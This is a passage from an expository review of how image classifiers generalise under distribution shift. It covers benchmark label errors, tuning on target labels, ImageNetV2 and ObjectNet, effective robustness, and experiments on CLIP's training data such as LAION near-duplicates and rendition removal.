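If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that recognises every image correctly will score about 95%. An adapted score of 90% would then leave about five points to explain instead of ten. A similar effect appears on ImageNet, where the DINOv3 probe of Siméoni and colleagues scores 88.4% with the original labels and 90.4% with a corrected set.

Faulty labels and images probably have a larger effect on Office-31. When Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced faulty Amazon images, accuracy from Webcam to Amazon rose by about ten points. Amazon is the target in two of the six pairs. If the effect is similar from DSLR to Amazon, the faults lower the six-pair average by about 10 × 2/6, or 3.3 points. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* reports an average of 90.7%, and the best average it lists for earlier methods is 90.8%. More than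 a third of the remaining errors could therefore come from faults in the test set. At this level of accuracy, differences of a tenth of a point between methods are not meaningful.

A target-trained reference largely avoids this problem, because faulty test labels lower its accuracy too. Without one, readers can easily mistake the effect of bad labels for a shift that the features failed to remove.

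### Tuning on target labels

Adaptation methods have settings to choose, such as *λ* in Deep Domain Confusion or when to stop training, and in real use there would be no target labels to guide the choice. A researcher who picks the settings with the best test score on a benchmark has used its target labels, even if the training did not. Tzeng and colleagues avoided this when they chose the width of their added layer. They picked 256 because it gave the lowest MMD, although another width scored higher on the test images.

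Such choices can affect accuracy substantially. Kim and colleagues varied the main settings of two adaptation methods on the shift from Office-Home's photographs to Clipart. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.2 points for a large Swin network and 8.3 points for a small one. If the scores at six settings were random draws from a normal distribution, the best would lie about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, or roughly five points for the large network and ten for the small one. Many methods' reported gains are about that size. This calculation estimates how much choosing the best setting by target accuracy could inflate results, but not how often that happens. The same settings worked best for small and large networks, so researchers can at least reuse them with a new backbone without consulting target labels again.

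A badly trained baseline also makes the gain from adaptation look larger. Kalluri and colleagues switched off adaptation in the published code of several methods. The resulting source-only classifiers should have scored the same, but their accuracy differed considerably. Some of the code used a larger classifier, stronger alterations to the training images, or an average over ten crops of each test image.

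The apparent gain from adaptation can depend heavily on whether the source-only baseline is copied from earlier papers or retrained. For ResNet-50 trained on Office-Home's photographs, the source-only scores that Kim and colleagues took from earlier papers average 51.7% over the other three domains. When they trained the same network themselves, it averaged 64.1%. The best adaptation method reached 72.8%, which is 21.1 points above the first baseline but only 8.7 above the second.

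Many papers also measure accuracy on the same target images that they used, without labels, for adaptation. This is reasonable if those are the only images that need classifying, as with a fixed archive. But it is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on new images, so Kalluri and colleagues held out a tenth of the target images.

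## Comparisons of many models on new photographs

Choosing settings by their accuracy on target labels can make an adaptation method look better than it is, and ImageNet scores may be inflated for a similar reason. For most of a decade, researchers compared new networks on the same 50,000 test photographs and kept the designs that scored best, so some of the apparent progress could have come from fitting those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by collecting new photographs with nearly the same procedure and running existing networks on both sets.

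This design needs no adaptation method and little new training. Researchers measure the accuracy of many classifiers, most of which already exist, on a standard test set and on a shifted set of new photographs, then plot the shifted accuracy against the standard accuracy. The plot shows whether models that do better on the standard set also do better on the new photographs, and by how much.

### ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

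Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs, by searching Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had done, for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They matched the original search terms closely and paid online workers to pick out valid images under the original instructions. Every network was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best network of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%.

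Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Fitting to the old test set is also an unlikely explanation. The newest networks came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues summarised the pattern with a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

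Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old photographs went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. The two sets therefore still differ systematically, despite the care taken to avoid this. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

ObjectNet differs much more from ImageNet. People who share photographs online tend to show objects in their usual settings, such as a chair upright in a room where chairs belong. To break this link, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by asking online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each request specified one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to place the object. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000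 of the 95,824 images they received, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

On the shared classes, six networks, ranging from AlexNet to the best network of 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 29%. In a preliminary test, seven people had an accuracy of about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the unusual rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For each class, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy. Averaged over classes, the gap between the best and worst rooms was 15 points. The gap was 20 points for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. However, ranking conditions and measuring their accuracy on the same images exaggerates these gaps. A class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 30% in every room, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 7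 points, and chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 points above the worst. The explanation is still plausible, but this breakdown is weak evidence for it.

### A line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely the regular pattern on ImageNetV2 holds. They assembled more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, with different designs, settings, training times and numbers of training images. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on held-out images from the source domain.

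Before fitting a line, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. This rescaling suits a quantity that can't exceed 100%, and it brought the points much closer to a line. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in rescaled target scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected version of it.

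| Source → target | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images → later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras → new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras → new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In further tests on several of these shifts, longer training, different settings or more source images moved a model along the line but not off it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this, since it allows target accuracy to vary widely unless the domains are close. Here source and target accuracy differ substantially, but source accuracy predicts target accuracy almost perfectly.

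The pattern fails on the tumour images that Koh and colleagues collected from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. A line also fit the results poorly for some artificial distortions and for a different split of the wildlife images.

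Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of when a line should appear. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the images of each form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the target domain, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by *α* and the clouds' width by *γ*, and the centres also move in a random direction. Then, for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

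probit(target accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × probit(source accuracy).

If *α* is 0.7 and *γ* is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy in the source domain gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on the probit scale, or about 92%, in the target domain. One with 84% gets 0.7, or about 76%. Training affects target accuracy only through source accuracy, unless the pretraining images contain information about the shift. A model pretrained on such images can lie above the line, because the random direction is then no longer independent of the model.

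### Effective robustness

A model above the line does better on the shifted photographs than its standard accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the excess *effective robustness*:

*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the standard and shifted sets, and *β* gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. To find *β*, they convert accuracies to log-odds, logit(*x*) = ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), which has much the same effect as the probit. They then fit a straight line to 78 models trained only on ImageNet.

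Recht and colleagues' scores are enough for a rough version. The line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 is

logit(*β*) = 0.929 × logit(acc₁) − 0.484,

and it comes within 0.6 points of the five other deep networks in their main results. DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ImageNet, which has a logit of 2.031. The line gives 0.929 × 2.031 − 0.484 = 1.403, which converts back to 80.3%. DINOv3's actual accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 81.4%, so its effective robustness is about 1.1 points.

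Effective robustness depends on the scale used to fit the line. The straight line of Recht and colleagues, fitted to accuracies rather than log-odds, predicts 77.9% for DINOv3, which gives an effective robustness of 3.5 points. Both lines describe the older networks well and diverge only at accuracies those networks never reached. An effective robustness of two or three points at the highest accuracies may therefore be due more to the choice of line than to the model.

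Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique intended to make them robust. On natural photographs, most of these techniques gave no effective robustness. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their advantage was small. Several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while that of one pretrained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection was slightly negative.

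A technique could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line, so positive effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the number of accuracy points a technique adds on the shifted set.

### CLIP above the line

CLIP was the first model to score far above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet-trained models on seven shifted test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames and sketches. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

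Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used ImageNet's labelled photographs to train a linear classifier on CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. The backbone was the same throughout, so the high effective robustness depended on the zero-shot classifier as well as the features.

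Models above the line also weren't always more accurate. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on all the natural shifts it tested, but were no more accurate on ImageNetV2.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that ImageNet accuracy tests an ImageNet-trained network on its own source domain, but CLIP never trained on that domain. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this can reverse which models appear more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others, using CLIP's approach, on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, the Flickr collection, then tested them all on ImageNetV2. With ImageNet as the standard test set, the YFCC models were generally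 above the line of the ImageNet models. With a test set drawn from YFCC as the standard, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line of the YFCC models. Each group looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's training domain, because its standard accuracy was then lower.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies at once:

logit(*β*) = *w*₁ × logit(acc on ImageNet) + *w*₂ × logit(acc on YFCC) + *b*.

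On a three-axis plot, the models now lie close to a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 million images from the web-crawled LAION collection. The web-trained models had the following average effective robustness, in points:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Standard set: ImageNet only | Standard sets: ImageNet and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNetV2 | 1.69 | −0.16 |
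| YFCC | ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| LAION | ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |

An extra predictor nearly always improves the fit on the models used to estimate it, so models left out of the fitting are a better test. For one such group, publicly available CLIP-style models trained on LAION, adding the predictor lowered effective robustness from 4.70 to 0.38 points on ImageNetV2 and from 6.94 to −1.35 on ObjectNet. Most of their apparent advantage on new photographs is therefore what one would expect from models that also do well on web images.

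This changes how to interpret the advantage but not its size, so someone choosing a classifier for unusual photographs still gets the higher accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly keeps ImageNet as the reference, and reports that most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts away from ImageNet than supervised models or their own fine-tuned versions. Captions alone don't seem to explain this robustness, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that models trained on the same images with and without captions mostly followed the same line.

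The two-set method also can't answer the question for the original CLIP, because it requires a test set drawn from the model's training data, which OpenAI has not released. The same is true of any other backbone with private training images.

### The strongest backbones of 2025 and 2026

The table below gives recent scores from Siméoni and colleagues, who trained linear probes on ImageNet and tested them on the other sets without further training. PE-Core is a backbone that Meta released in 2025 and trained, like CLIP, on images with text. The table also includes ResNet-152 for comparison, with scores from Recht and Barbu and their colleagues. The values in the "predicted" column come from the line through AlexNet and ResNet-152.

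| Backbone | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNetV2, predicted | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | – | 29% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| PE-Core | 89.3% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

The three strongest backbones still lose 7.0 to 7.7 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with 11.3 for ResNet-152. These backbones were trained on billions of images, yet predictions based on networks from 2012 and 2015 are all within about a point of their actual ImageNetV2 scores. Almost all of the reduction in the gap is associated with higher accuracy on ImageNet itself.

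The gap on ObjectNet has shrunk much more, from 40–45 points in 2019 to 9.1–10.5 now. The choice of classes may explain part of the remaining gap, because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes and Barbu and colleagues found the 113 shared ones slightly harder than average. PE-Core still gets about one in five ObjectNet pictures wrong, compared with about one in twenty for people.

Among strong backbones, ImageNet accuracy also no longer predicts accuracy well on ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd positions. In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, DINOv3, AM-RADIOv2.5, EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 all scored between 87.9% and 88.4% on ImageNet. Their scores ranged from 79.3% to 81.4% on ImageNetV2, but from 68.4% to 79.0% on ObjectNet.

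Model size makes an even larger difference. The smallest DINOv3 network, which has 21 million parameters and would run on a laptop, scores 87.0% on ImageNet with corrected labels, 3.4 points below the largest, but 50.9% on ObjectNet, 28 points below the largest. The results for the largest networks therefore don't apply to the versions that many people have the hardware to run.

These backbones were still competitive in late 2026. *IronViT* (September 2026) compares several newer encoders in zero-shot classification on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and three other variants. PE-Core and SigLIP 2 have the highest averages.

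The test sets may no longer measure what their creators intended. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the usual test sets represent shifts relative to ImageNet, but the strongest models no longer train on ImageNet. A photograph unlike anything in ImageNet may be ordinary on the web. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, add that results on ImageNet variants may overestimate CLIP's robustness, citing worse results on test sets built to expose misleading associations.

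### Hard pictures, wrong labels and unknown causes

Accuracy can drop on new pictures partly because they are harder to classify, and Miller and colleagues found a sign of this with CIFAR-10. They tested networks trained on ImageNet on pictures from CIFAR-10 and its re-collection, without training them on either. These networks had not been fitted to the original pictures, but they were still somewhat less accurate on the new ones. Their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that both difficulty and shift contributed to the usual drop.

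Earlier studies, cited by both Miller and colleagues and Taori and colleagues, found that people find the original and re-collected pictures about equally easy. The same holds for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Unrecognisable pictures are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in accuracy. But pictures that are equally easy for people can differ in difficulty for a network, so human accuracy can't replace a reference model trained on the target data.

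ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, too few for a training set, and ObjectNet's terms of use forbid training on it. Barbu and colleagues, who set those terms, made one exception. They kept ResNet-152's features and retrained only its last layer on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. Fitting a new classifier to the same features therefore recovered at least 21 points of the loss. The retrained classifier still got half of the pictures wrong, either because 64 images per class are too few or because the features lack the necessary information. A similar experiment with DINOv3 or PE-Core would show how much of their remaining error on ObjectNet is due to shift.

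Wrong labels in the shifted set also add to the measured drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues note that Ali Borji found possible labelling problems in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop remained after accounting for them. Label errors in the standard set reduce the measured drop. Correcting them raises DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy by two points, which would widen its gap to ImageNetV2 from 7.0 to 9.0 points unless ImageNetV2's labels contain similar mistakes.

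Photographing existing pictures again avoids the problem that new pictures may be harder to classify. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures and on photographs of those pictures taken from screens and prints. The content and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the new capture conditions. Comparing the two versions of each picture also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the classifier may have got 5% of the pictures newly wrong, or 15% newly wrong and 10% newly right. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet have no such pairs, so their results can't distinguish these cases. However, re-photographing a picture can't show an object from a new angle or in a different room.

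The largest limitation of these comparisons is that they can't show which differences between models affect accuracy on new photographs, because existing models differ in many ways at once and nobody assigned those differences at random. CLIP, for example, differs from a ResNet trained on ImageNet in its training images, its use of captions and its way of classifying, and often in its design and size. A close correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on new photographs also doesn't mean that every change that raises the first will raise the second. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features raised its ImageNet accuracy by nine points but lowered its accuracy on ObjectNet.

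## Experiments that control what web-scale models were trained on

To find out why some models do better than others on new images, researchers can train the models themselves and change only the training images. Such experiments matter most for *web-scale models*, such as SigLIP 2, which learn from at least hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. In tests by Siméoni and colleagues, a linear probe fitted to SigLIP 2's features on ImageNet photographs scored 92.2% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 71.8% on sketches. The backbone may have learned enough from photographs to recognize a dog in any style, or it may have trained on many drawings of dogs.

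These scores come from two test sets: ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes. Such pictures are rare in ImageNet's training set but may be common in a web-scale model's. *Domain contamination* occurs when the training data contains images in the style of a test domain thought to be new to the model. It can occur without copies of the test images, since a model that never trained on a particular sketch may still have trained on millions of others.

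### The choice of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the written class names used in testing, and the training objective. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, then compared a CLIP-style network trained on the photographs and text with an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs and their class labels. Captions made little difference when the images stayed the same.

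They then trained a network on 15 million Flickr images from YFCC without their captions, and turned it into a classifier by fine-tuning it on the images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and was about as robust as a CLIP-style model trained on the full captions, which scored 37.9%. Changing the class descriptions, the training objective or the number of images made little difference to robustness. Miller and colleagues had already found this for the number of images.

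That left the choice of images as the main cause, but Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the images mattered. It could have been a wider variety of photographs, near-copies of the test images, or the presence of sketches and paintings.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

Because CLIP's training images are private, later experiments used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared CLIP features to find LAION-400M images that resembled those in the test sets. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

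A CLIP model trained on the web images correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in the training data and 35% of those whose closest training image was least similar. This does not prove that the near-copies helped, because common, easily drawn objects may have more close matches on the web and also be easier to classify.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close matches and trained new models. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch. If the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for instance, they deleted all web images above 0.6. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left none closer to a test sketch than its best ImageNet match.

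Removing close matches to the test sketches from the training data lowered the web-trained model's accuracy on those sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so the web-trained model kept about 31 points of its 36-point advantage. Removing close matches to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that dataset from 72.9% to 69.5%. Accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed, though there were only 266,000 close matches to remove.

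These results show that near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but not how CLIP would do without sketches in its training data. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged, the procedure removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of many other animals and objects.

### Training without drawings and paintings

Some of the same researchers then tried to remove the whole domain (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They started with the roughly 200 million images left in LAION-400M after duplicates and very similar images were removed, and labelled a random 19,000 of them by hand. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, such as the individual hairs in fur, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and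 graphics. Collages, pictures that were mostly text and other unclear cases counted as ambiguous.

They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels to recognise an image's domain, and used the remaining 6,000 to choose and test them. They put purity ahead of quantity by setting a threshold at which 98% of the images accepted into each category, natural or rendition, were correctly classified in validation. At that threshold, the chosen natural-image classifier missed more than half of the natural images. The procedure still yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the full collection. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

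In their 2023 experiment, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed close matches to six test sets at once from the original collection. The same classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. That is about 12 million images, or roughly three quarters of the renditions found in the original collection at the strict threshold.

The test sets were also mixed. In ImageNet-R and several parts of DomainNet, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite domain, such as photographs among the clip art. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed these images too, then trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of 57 million images. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

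| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| 57 million random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The model in the second row is nearly a target-trained reference for the model in the first. Both have the same design, number of training images and test images, but only the second was trained on renditions. The 23-point difference is therefore a good estimate of how much accuracy the first model loses on renditions because it wasn't trained on them.

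The estimate could be slightly too high or too low. The 13 million renditions probably include some near-copies of test images, which would make the reference too high. Removing such copies in the earlier experiment lowered the sketch score by about five points, so they are unlikely to account for most of the 23 points. The natural collection also contained some images that were ambiguous or renditions, about one to three million if 2% to 5% of its images were wrongly accepted, as the validation and test results suggest. A model trained on a purer collection might score below 17.81%.

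Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives only the illusion of generalising to new domains. Their results support a weaker claim, because a model trained on photographs had still learned a good deal that applied to drawings. Most of the test sets had hundreds of classes, so guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, and the model did much better than that. They also found that a model trained on a larger number of natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

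Drawings in the training data also can't explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified), models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web images. The natural-image models had much lower effective robustness only on renditions. Web photographs may include more odd angles and untidy rooms than ImageNet's do, and the experiment did not remove such photographs.

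### How far the result extends

The experiment tested one type of shift and one network design, a small version of CLIP called ViT-B/32. Current backbones are trained on far more images. DINOv3's pretraining collection is about 30 times as large as the experiment's largest, and SigLIP 2's is about 175 times as large.

There is some evidence that the result holds at larger scales. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues also trained models on between 4 million and 45 million natural images, and compared each with a model trained on equally many random web images. On most rendition test sets, the natural-only model had about 40% of the other model's accuracy at every size. They also argue, based on findings by Fang and colleagues, that other network designs and training objectives should behave similarly, which is plausible. However, a trend from 4 million to 57 million images is weak evidence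 about training on 10 billion, and they did not train a backbone like DINOv3 without renditions.

Training at that scale is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead. They trained it further on 595,000 captioned images while adjusting its features so that a classifier could not tell DomainNet images from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the additional training alone.

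The model seems to have lost some of its ability to classify DomainNet images in general, and it probably did not forget sketches specifically. Its accuracy on DomainNet's photographs fell from 80.5% to 73.3%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%. The method takes little compute, but it is a poor substitute for training a model that has never processed a sketch.

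### New combinations of style and class

A model may have trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats but not on sketches of dogs. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied such cases by training CLIP models from scratch on small datasets with known contents. The datasets combined captioned ImageNet photographs with selected parts of DomainNet, and the photographs covered all the classes. The table gives accuracy on sketches of one group of DomainNet classes.

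| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of DomainNet classes not in the test | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and Quickdraw's rough line drawings. Adding them closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. This is generalisation to a style missing from the added images, although paintings and clip art are more like sketches than photographs are.

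Sketches of other classes helped only if those classes were not possible answers in the test. For each test sketch, the model had to choose among all the DomainNet classes. If it had trained on sketches of only some of them, it could learn to assign every sketch to one of those, and so label a sketch of a dog as a cat. Sketches of classes outside DomainNet could not cause this error, and accuracy was almost nine points higher with them than with the sketches of DomainNet classes.

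These results may explain why so much accuracy remained in the 2023 experiment. The web images still included millions of sketches and paintings of other things, and the model could combine what it learned from them with what it learned from photographs of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say other factors could have contributed.

The model could not always make such combinations. On Quickdraw, one model scored 50.7% on classes it had seen as Quickdraw drawings in training and 1.7% on classes it had seen only in other styles. The network's processing of Quickdraw drawings also overlapped less with its processing of other styles. It had apparently learned to handle these drawings separately, so training on other pictures of the same objects helped little.

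Kempf and colleagues also found that their CLIP models were more robust than ordinary classifiers trained with the same mixture of styles. Fang and colleagues had found no such advantage from captions, so captions may help somewhat under conditions the earlier experiments did not cover. The choice of images, though, had a large effect in both sets of experiments.

### Distortions made to be new

Another way to test a web-scale model on an unfamiliar domain is to create images of a kind that hardly exists on the web. The older ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred and compressed pictures. The researchers behind *LAION-C* therefore designed six stranger distortions:

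- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches taken from other photographs.

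They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. To check that the distorted images were unusual for the web, they compared the average and spread of image features in each test set with those of LAION images. On this measure, the distance from LAION was about 70 for the new distortions and about 40 for ImageNet-C's.

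They tested 58 models and 19 university students. The students saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the model with the highest average, a very large version of EVA. EVA was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Each score is an average over the five distortion strengths.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average person | Best person |
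|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Most models did much worse on these pictures than on ImageNet-C, and the differences between models were larger. Still, the best model averaged 12 points more than the best-performing people and scored more than three times as high as ResNet-50, even though the distortions were meant to be new to both models. An advantage this large would be surprising if web-scale models succeeded only because they had trained on the test domain. The result suggests that better backbones also handle conditions they have not trained on better, at least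 when the underlying picture is an ordinary photograph.

The comparison with people is less impressive when broken down by distortion, because EVA beat the best people by a wide margin on three distortions but trailed them on the other three. Two of its three wins were on distortions that cover parts of the picture, much as EVA's pretraining did, and the researchers suggest that this kind of training may help. If so, the task was partly familiar to the model even though the images were new. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object on average, and some models still found the right class from the visible background, which isn't quite the same as recognising the object.

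The researchers also trained one model on the distortions, which provides a reference score. This model, a large network pretrained on two billion LAION images, scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures from the 16 classes and 57.3% on the distorted ones. After training on more than 336,000 distorted images, it averaged 87.7% across the six distortions. So

99.8 − 57.3 = (99.8 − 87.7) + (87.7 − 57.3) = 12.1 + 30.4.

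About 12 points of the loss remained after training on the distortions, probably because the distortions destroyed information. The other 30 points came from the model's unfamiliarity with the distortions. Some of the recovered accuracy may depend on clues specific to these distortions, which nobody would expect a model to know in advance. Even so, a strong web-scale model lost a great deal of accuracy that it could have kept with the right training.

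On these tests, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both are now far behind the best general-purpose models. The tests also predate DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on ImageNet-C, where its error score was 19.6, compared with 30.0 for SigLIP 2. But corruptions of that kind are common on the web, so the result does not show how either backbone would handle a distortion it had never encountered.

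### When earlier exposure is enough

For many users, this is not a problem. If someone wants to sort scanned paintings, a model's accuracy on them is just as useful when the model has already trained on millions of paintings, whether or not anyone calls it generalisation. In the experiments by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, a broader training collection greatly improved results on renditions while barely worsening them on photographs, so collecting more kinds of image is a sensible way to build a better model.

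A high score on sketches can mislead when it is used to predict accuracy on a domain that the training data did not cover, such as a specialist kind of image that is rare on the web. For that prediction, the 17.81% scored by the model trained only on photographs is more informative than the 39.58% scored by the one trained on random web images. Users often can't tell whether the training data covered their domain, because the model's developers have not released the training images.

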